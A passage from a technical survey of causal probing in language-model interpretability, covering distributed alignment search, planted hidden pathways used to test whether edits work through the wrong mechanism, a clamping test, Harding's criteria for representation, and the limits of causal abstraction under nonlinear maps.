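The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS flipped about 70% of answers when it edited the running sum and 4% when it edited the MLP. They differ on whether an effect that relies on a disconnected part should count as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of their small network would make the misleading direction look like the correct one. Their case depends on treating the MLP as a meaningful unit. But the failure of the full copy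 is strong evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use this MLP to find the name.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which edits succeed through the normal computation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet") and choosing between "he" and "she" ("The king from Paris said that").

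Each pathway consists of 24 units in a layer above the edit. A unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. If that largest value is 4 and b is 4.3, the unit stays at 0 on all prompts, and the model's behaviour doesn't change. An edit that raises u·x to 5.3 switches the unit on. Half the units use directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and the other half use directions in which they hardly vary.

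Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway. The first adds new silent units, the second drives one existing neuron beyond its usual values, and the third does the same to 64 neurons. They call the first three visible because some unit behaves abnormally. The fourth changes 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

They reran each edit with the pathways switched off. A *wrong-mechanism success* is an edit that produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on.

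### Can researchers detect the wrong mechanism?

An obvious warning sign would be an edited vector far from all natural ones. Liu and Chen tested several such distances and compared them with their own *clamping test*, which looks at later layers instead. For each neuron in the later MLP parts, they recorded the range of its activations on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the edited run and forced every neuron to stay within its range. The score is

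(logit difference − logit difference with clamping) / typical natural logit difference

where positive values favour the edited model's answer, and a negative score counts as 0. If clamping reduces the logit difference from 6 to 1, and 4 is typical for natural prompts, the score is 1.25.

The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, where random guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers the averages for the four models and, for visible pathways, all three kinds.

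| Measure | Gender, visible | Gender, within range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural vector | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance from natural vectors was worse than guessing at telling the two kinds of success apart for every model, because edits that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than edits that worked through the normal computation. A second measure, which estimates the local shape of the natural data, did equally badly. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a hidden pathway, whereas the normal computation often needs a larger one. If so, the result may partly reflect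 how strongly they made the hidden pathways respond.

Clamping worked well for visible pathways, as expected, since the researchers had planted exactly the abnormality it is meant to detect. It was unreliable for pathways within the normal range, which are a harder test. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones first helped, but this version still scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task.

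The exact figures are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setting on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

The experiment also confirms that a search for effective directions tends to find hidden pathways. When the researchers trained DAS on the gender task in models with visible pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of successful edits. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers reduced the share of successful edits that relied mostly on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The edits still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases, so a usable normal route had been available.

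### How often does it happen in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if its score exceeded 1, meaning that abnormal activity contributed more than a typical natural logit difference. For full copies, mean-difference edits and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia were suspicious, and no successes in Qwen2.5-7B were.

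The exception was a restricted form of DAS, which is barred from using the representation's main directions of variation or the direction that ordinary DAS finds. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task were suspicious (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). All of these were edits to the last token at layer 20. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one direction excluded was suspicious. Restricted DAS is an unusual kind of experiment, and it succeeded in only 6% of attempts on average across the layers and tokens tested, though in 28% in one setting. The suspicious successes are also only candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

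The 0.8% rate is good evidence that standard edits rarely depend on strongly abnormal neurons, but it is little evidence about unusual combinations of normal activations. In a positive control using models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through pathways within the normal range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden route through attention.

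### What carries over to edits made with probes

Liu and Chen tested one edit common in causal probing, which shifts a representation by the difference between class means. At most 0.2% of its successes in unmodified models were suspicious, even though some shifts were up to five times the normal length. They did not test edits that use trained probes, such as INLP, AlterRep, FGSM or PGD.

A probe's training doesn't use the model's output, so nothing in it favours a hidden pathway. But an edit can still activate such a pathway if it is too strong. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, planted visible pathways afterwards, and applied the old directions at up to four times the normal strength. On the gender task, the pathways were responsible for most of the logit difference in 31% to 77% of the successes, depending on the model and kind of pathway. AlterRep with α = 4 also moves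 a vector well beyond an exact reflection. Choosing the strength with the largest effect on the output also brings back some of the selection that makes DAS vulnerable.

The results for DAS also carry over better to some probes than to others. *Pretty Linear Liars* explains why, using linear regression probes. Along each principal component of the representations, the probe's weight is

covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

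where λ is the strength of the weight penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. The paper tests this on birth years in Llama-2-7B by copying one person's value along the probe's direction to another person. The squared error between the model's answer and the intended decade was 13.7 with an unpenalised probe, the same as with no edit. It was 7.1 with a penalised probe and 6.4 with DAS. In a small transformer, the directions of the penalised probe were within 29° of those found by DAS, while those of the unpenalised probe were almost at right angles to them.

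Unpenalised probes are therefore more likely to miss an effect than to produce a false one, at least when the size of the edit comes from real inputs. Penalised probes find directions more like those of DAS, so the warnings about DAS apply more to them. However, the researchers in this study chose the penalty by its effect on the output, which would itself favour such directions.

Barez and colleagues describe the same kind of copying for a whole subspace found by a linear probe. This avoids extreme values along the probe's directions, but the copied values may still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the vector, as in the circle example.

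Some researchers check how much an edit changes the vector. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) measures this for probe-guided edits in a network that plans routes. At edit strength 3, the change was 15% as long as the original vector, and the cosine between the original and edited vectors was 0.99. At strength 10, the figures were 50% and 0.90. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much unedited vectors differ from each other.

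*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 between original and edited vectors in Gemma 3, which it describes as well within the natural range. But 95% of pairs of natural vectors had a cosine of at least 0.997, so a cosine of 0.99 could be quite unusual. Better evidence comes from edits at other token positions, which changed the vectors about as much but did not produce the effect. General disruption therefore probably doesn't explain the effect, though a hidden pathway at the one position where edits worked still could.

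Distance performed badly in Liu and Chen's experiment, so clamping later layers would be a more informative check for probe-based edits. It requires only natural prompts that lead to the same answer, not knowledge of how the researcher chose the direction.

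## What can an intervention establish about what a model represents?

Suppose that an edit to the [MASK] vector makes BERT prefer "lock" to "locks" after "the boy with the keys", that random edits don't have this effect, and that clamping the later layers doesn't undo it. A cautious conclusion is that some direction in the vector affects the choice of verb form. A researcher could also conclude that BERT uses the subject's number, or even that BERT represents it, but each of these stronger claims needs a further premise.

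| Claim | Evidence for it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's number is decodable | A probe predicts it in new sentences | The probe doesn't rely on a shortcut, such as the number of the nearest noun |
| A direction affects the output | Moving the vector along it changes the choice of verb more than random edits do | Nothing about number, since the claim holds whatever the direction encodes |
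| BERT uses the subject's number | Switching the encoded number switches the verb | The edit changed nothing else that affects the verb, and real sentences affect the verb in the same way |
| BERT represents the subject's number | BERT uses the number, and wrong values explain some of its errors | Representation requires no more than this, and the content is the subject's number, not something that merely accompanies it |

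A direction can affect the output even if the model doesn't use it for the task being studied. For instance, when Solinsky and Pakhomov increased their feature, the model's choice of verb shifted, but in unedited prompts the feature followed the wrong noun.

### What an edit has to change

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention may affect Y only through X. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply a broadly interventionist view to neural networks. They write that explaining a behaviour means finding what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would happen if things were different.

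Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes several variables at once. For "the boy with the key", a vector (z, m) again encodes the number of the subject, "boy", and of the neighbouring noun, "key", with 1 for singular and −1 for plural. The logit difference between "locks" and "lock" is 3z in one invented model, which therefore uses the subject's number, and 3m in another, which uses the neighbouring noun's.

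| Edit | Vector | Model that uses the subject | Model that uses the neighbouring noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Both nouns switched (fat-handed) | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| Only the subject switched | (−1, 1) | −3 | 3 |
| Only the neighbouring noun switched | (1, −1) | 3 | −3 |

After the fat-handed edit, the two models behave identically. Edits based on probes are often fat-handed because probes also pick up correlated properties, as Kumar and colleagues showed. An edit may also damage something that no probe was checking, or work through a pathway that real text never activates, like the pathways Liu and Chen planted. In all these cases, the output changes as predicted even though the model may not use the subject's number.

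A vector in a real model has no separate component for grammatical number. The researcher replaces the whole vector h with another vector h′, so the intervention is strictly do(h = h′). Writing it as do(Z = plural) assumes that all the vectors that encode "plural" would lead to the same outcome. In the earlier example x = (s + n, n), the vectors (2, 3) and (−4, −3) both encode s = −1. If a later layer uses n, they can lead to different outputs, and setting s to −1 then has no single effect.

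### Why a null result does not show disuse

When an edit does not change the output, the model may not use the edited information. The simplest other explanation is that the edit failed, which a validation probe can reveal. But even completely removing the information at one place in the model can leave the output unchanged.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to a house burned down by a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike. Either alone would have destroyed the house, so preventing one would not have saved it. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined.

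Suppose a singular subject leaves two marks in the model, A and B, each with the value 1, and removal sets a mark to 0. The table shows the logit difference between "locks" and "lock" in three invented models. The first model uses only mark A. In the second, either mark is enough. In the third, mark B is a backup that a later layer reads only if mark A is missing.

| Edit | Only A used | Either is enough | B is a backup |
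|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B removed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A has no effect in the second and third models, although both use it. Removing both marks reveals this but doesn't distinguish the two models. To tell them apart, a researcher could remove A while holding the backup's contribution at zero, its value in the unedited run. The logit difference would then fall to 0 in the third model.

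BERT can make up for some edits, as when later layers restored much of the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had removed.

*Representation in large language models* is optimistic about cases where a model holds several copies of the same information, because a researcher can rerun the model on the same input and remove different copies each time. But it is hard to know where the copies are, and even ten possible copies allow 1,023 different combinations of removals. For a null result to be good evidence that the model doesn't use a property, the removal must therefore be complete, cover every place from which later layers could recover the property, and use a method that has worked on something the model is known to use.

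### Interventional and counterfactual questions

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* points out that, in Pearl's framework, switching a representation answers an interventional question, although many papers call the switched representation "counterfactual". An interventional question asks how likely each outcome is when someone sets a variable. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen and with the same random influences.

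Interventional and counterfactual questions can have different answers when a model samples its words at random. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "locks" if the number is below that word's probability, which is 0.6 before an edit and 0.3 after it. The interventional answer is that the edited model writes "locks" 30% of the time. The counterfactual question is whether an unedited model that wrote "locks" on one occasion would still have written it with the edit and the same number. That number must have been below 0.6, and half of the numbers below 0.6 are also below 0.3, so the chance is 50%.

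The distinction makes little difference for logits. BERT always produces the same logits for the same text, so comparing them before and after an edit answers both questions about that edit.

Calling the vector produced by a probe-based edit "counterfactual" can also mislead, because it is only an estimate of what the [MASK] vector would have been if the sentence had begun with "the boys". Running BERT on that sentence gives the exact vector. Researchers use the estimate because copying the whole real vector would not show which of its differences from the original mattered.

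### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a way to test the claim that a model represents something. The starting point is three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses this information for its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding turns each condition into a test:

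- *Information*: a probe predicts the property well on new inputs.
- *Use*: an edit that makes probes less certain about the property, but hardly changes the predictions of probes for other properties, makes the output worse in the expected way.
- *Misrepresentation*: an edit that moves the probes' predictions towards the true value, and again leaves other properties alone, improves the output in the expected way.

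Harding's example for the second test is "The man with the children [MASK] at us". If an edit removes grammatical number from the vector and BERT then assigns "waves" and "wave" about equal probability, BERT seems to have used number. But the edit might also have damaged the vector's encoding of the sentence's grammatical structure, which a probe for that structure would reveal.

The words "in the expected way" exclude other kinds of damage. Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the model uses grammatical number to predict the verb, removing number should bring both probabilities towards 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" could also count as worse performance, but the singular verb would still be far more probable than the plural.

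Nobody knows how a model's later layers read a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires an edit to work for every plausible probe. In practice, a researcher can train several probes and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones. Harding also suggests using Tucker and colleagues' dropout probes.

Millière matches these conditions to the experiments on verb agreement. Probes decode the subject's number, removing that information harms agreement, and *Under the Hood* improved a model's accuracy by correcting it. He concludes that causal probing provides "preliminary evidence" that language models represent syntactic features. "Preliminary" seems right, because the evidence comes from different models (the correction was in an LSTM, not BERT) and few of the experiments used probes to check other properties.

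Two of Harding's tests, including the use test, are also easier to pass than they should be. In the use test, any increase in a probe's uncertainty counts as a loss of information. In an earlier example, LEACE set a component s to 0.4 in every sentence, and a validation probe's score was 10s. For a plural subject, s rises from −1 to 0.4. The probe goes from near certainty of "plural" to 98% "singular", and its entropy rises from less than 0.001 bits to 0.13 bits. By Harding's definition, the vector now carries less information about number relative to this probe, although the edit almost completely switched the number from plural to singular for this sentence.

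The misrepresentation test has a similar gap, because it can count a vector as having misrepresented the number even though the probe already favoured the correct value. This happens if the probe gives the correct value a probability of 60%, an edit raises this to 95%, and the model then chooses the right verb. It could have happened often in *Under the Hood*, where a probe was frequently right even in sentences the model got wrong. A stricter test would use only cases where the probes favoured the wrong value before the edit.

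### Objections to calling it representation

*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, because an error need not come from a misrepresentation. In its example, two drivers have the same accurate map of Toronto. The driver who aligns it correctly reliably arrives, while the one who always holds it the wrong way round reliably gets lost. Similarly, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers, but probes could still recover the right ones.

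The objection shows that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. It is a weaker reason to drop the requirement that a representation can be wrong, because a misprinted map can still send a careful driver to the wrong street. For the subject's number, an intervention can test this directly by changing only the number encoded in BERT's vector. If the vector encodes "plural" when the subject is singular, BERT should choose a plural verb.

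Information alone can't explain what a misrepresentation is. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates this with a person who puts on prism glasses and at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the amount of information doesn't reveal the error.

The same paper notes that the information a state carries isn't enough to determine what it represents either. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about several things at once. Similarly, the "plural" direction in the [MASK] vector could mean that the subject is plural, or that the next verb has no "-s". One way to test this is with a sentence like "the boy with the keys hurt [MASK]", where the missing word is "himself" or "themselves". If editing the vector along the direction found with verbs also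 switched the pronoun, "the subject is plural" would be the better description. If it didn't, the result would be less informative, because Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number differently for different kinds of word.

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but no system uses them to stand for it. For a richer kind of representation, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires later operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, and not just to its position in a space of statistical or syntactic relations. Causal probing alone can't show this sensitivity, because each edit changes a state's position in a vector space.

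Harding deliberately ties representation to a particular task, which avoids the question of how a model's states could refer to the outside world. How serious this is depends on the property. Grammatical number is a property of the text that BERT receives, so Harding's approach suits it well. A claim that a model represents the city of Paris, and not just the way people write about Paris, would need further argument.

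### Matching a model to an algorithm

An edit to a single property tests one causal link. *Causal abstraction* extends this to a whole explanation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and checks whether edits to the model have the same effects as the corresponding edits to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

One function translates an edit to the neural network into an edit to the algorithm, and another translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm. Editing the network and then translating its resulting state must give the same state as translating the edit and running the algorithm with that edit.

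A simple algorithm for verb agreement stores the subject's number z and the neighbouring noun's number m, and chooses the verb from z alone. If BERT implements it, changing its encoding of z should change the verb, but changing its encoding of m should not.

A network may not store the grammatical numbers of two nouns in separate components. Suppose it stores (z + m, z − m), where z is the subject's number and m is the other noun's, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural. Then "the boy with the keys" gives (0, 2) and "the boys with the key" gives (0, −2). Copying the first component from the second sentence into the first changes nothing, and copying the second component switches both nouns. But copying the projection onto the direction (1, 1) gives (−2, 0), which encodes "the boys with the keys", so this intervention changes only the subject's number.

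Causal abstraction therefore allows an invertible map from the network's components to new variables before the comparison. In the example, the map is a rotation and a rescaling. Geiger and colleagues report a similar case in a network trained to judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. Researchers found no algorithm in groups of individual neurons, but after a rotation the network matched an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

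### When every algorithm fits

A match between a network and an algorithm is weaker evidence of what the network represents if any map between the two is allowed. For example, a network might store two values, z and m, each either 1 or −1, and choose the verb from z. A different algorithm for the same task first computes whether the two nouns agree, c = z × m, and then chooses the verb from c × m. It also always gives the right verb, because m × m = 1 and so c × m = z.

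Under the nonlinear map (z, m) → (c, m), the network matches this second algorithm perfectly. "The boy with the keys" has z = 1 and m = −1, so c = −1. "The boy with the key" has c = 1. Copying c from the second sentence into the first gives c = 1 and m = −1, and the algorithm then predicts the plural verb because 1 × (−1) = −1. To make the same edit in the network, the map is inverted to give z = c × m = −1 and m = −1, and the network also predicts the plural verb. The two agree for every other pair of sentences as well, even though the map compares the two nouns and the network never does.

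Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is a general problem. If the map can be any invertible function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- there are at most countably many inputs, as with texts;
- different inputs lead to different vectors in every layer;
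- every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and suitably ordered, for the algorithm's variables to fit.

Because the vector identifies the input, the map can act roughly as a lookup table. For each input and edit, it can return a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after that edit.

Researchers want to use causal abstraction to learn which of several algorithms a network uses when all of them would give the same answers. The theorem undermines that use. It does not apply to algorithms whose answers differ from the network's. For example, a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects would not match a rule that always makes them agree with the neighbouring noun.

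Sutter and colleagues' experiments go beyond the theorem, because some of their networks couldn't do the task. They used sentences like those in the GPT-2 experiment, where the model must complete "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. They trained nonlinear maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and scored each map by the share of edits after which the network gave the algorithm's answer. Models of every size reached a perfect score even with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

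A map that fits a random network must have learned much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had already shown that large probes can do the same, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on how much complexity to allow in a probe.

### Does assuming linear encoding solve the problem?

A linear map can't compute the product z × m, so it can't match the network in the example to the algorithm that compares the nouns. This is a good reason for the restriction, because the network itself must compute anything the map can't. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the linear map's score roughly followed the largest model's performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end.

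The success of linear interventions doesn't show that models encode properties only linearly, because a linear method can't find other encodings. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's length. They knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but that may be partly because linear methods are so widely used.

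There is an independent reason to expect that encodings are usually linear. Most of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices, so later layers can easily read a property that lies along a direction. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify this intuition formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

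Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network does in new cases. They suggest that linear maps may be preferable because such maps stay closer to how the network works, and so are more likely to hold in those cases.

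The two agreement algorithms make the same predictions for "the boy with the keys" but differ on "the boy [MASK] the door". The algorithm that compares two nouns makes no prediction there because the subject has no neighbouring noun, while the one that uses only the subject's number still makes one.

Sutter and colleagues' own results support testing maps on new cases. A nonlinear map scored low on names that were absent from its training data. With familiar names, the maps had worked even on new sentences, so an ordinary split into training and test data would not have exposed this failure. New cases have to differ from the training data in a way that a memorised codebook can't cover. This test applies to both linear and nonlinear maps, so it is a better safeguard than linearity alone.

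The choice between linear and nonlinear probes raises the same question, because a flexible probe can also do computing that the model doesn't.

### Properties that nobody has named

Causal probing can test only properties that a researcher has thought of. Davies and Khakzar contrast it with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, which searches for features without a predefined list. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, and may give it a name that fits only the examples they examined.

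The risk is greatest when two properties always coincide in the test sentences. English present-tense verbs take an "-s" after "the boy" but not after "I" or "you". If all the test subjects are nouns, the subject is singular whenever the verb needs an "-s", so an edit that switches "locks" to "lock" is equally good evidence that the edited direction encodes either property. The sentence "I [MASK] happy yesterday" could help separate them. An edit from singular to plural should shift BERT from "was" to "were" if the direction encodes number, but should have little effect if it encodes the need for an "-s".

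The problem also affects checks on side effects, because nobody can train a probe for every other property. Harding recommends testing many properties, since a new probe doesn't require running the language model again, and suggests asking experts or even the model itself for candidates. Harding also proposes choosing the smallest edit that works, to protect properties that nobody has considered. This is sensible but not sufficient, because LEACE makes the smallest edit of its kind and still altered the encoding of the neighbouring noun in the earlier example.

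Harding suggests that if two properties are so entangled that no edit can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the vector represents. Before accepting this, a researcher should try describing the properties differently, as researchers did for Othello when they switched from disc colours to "mine" and "yours".
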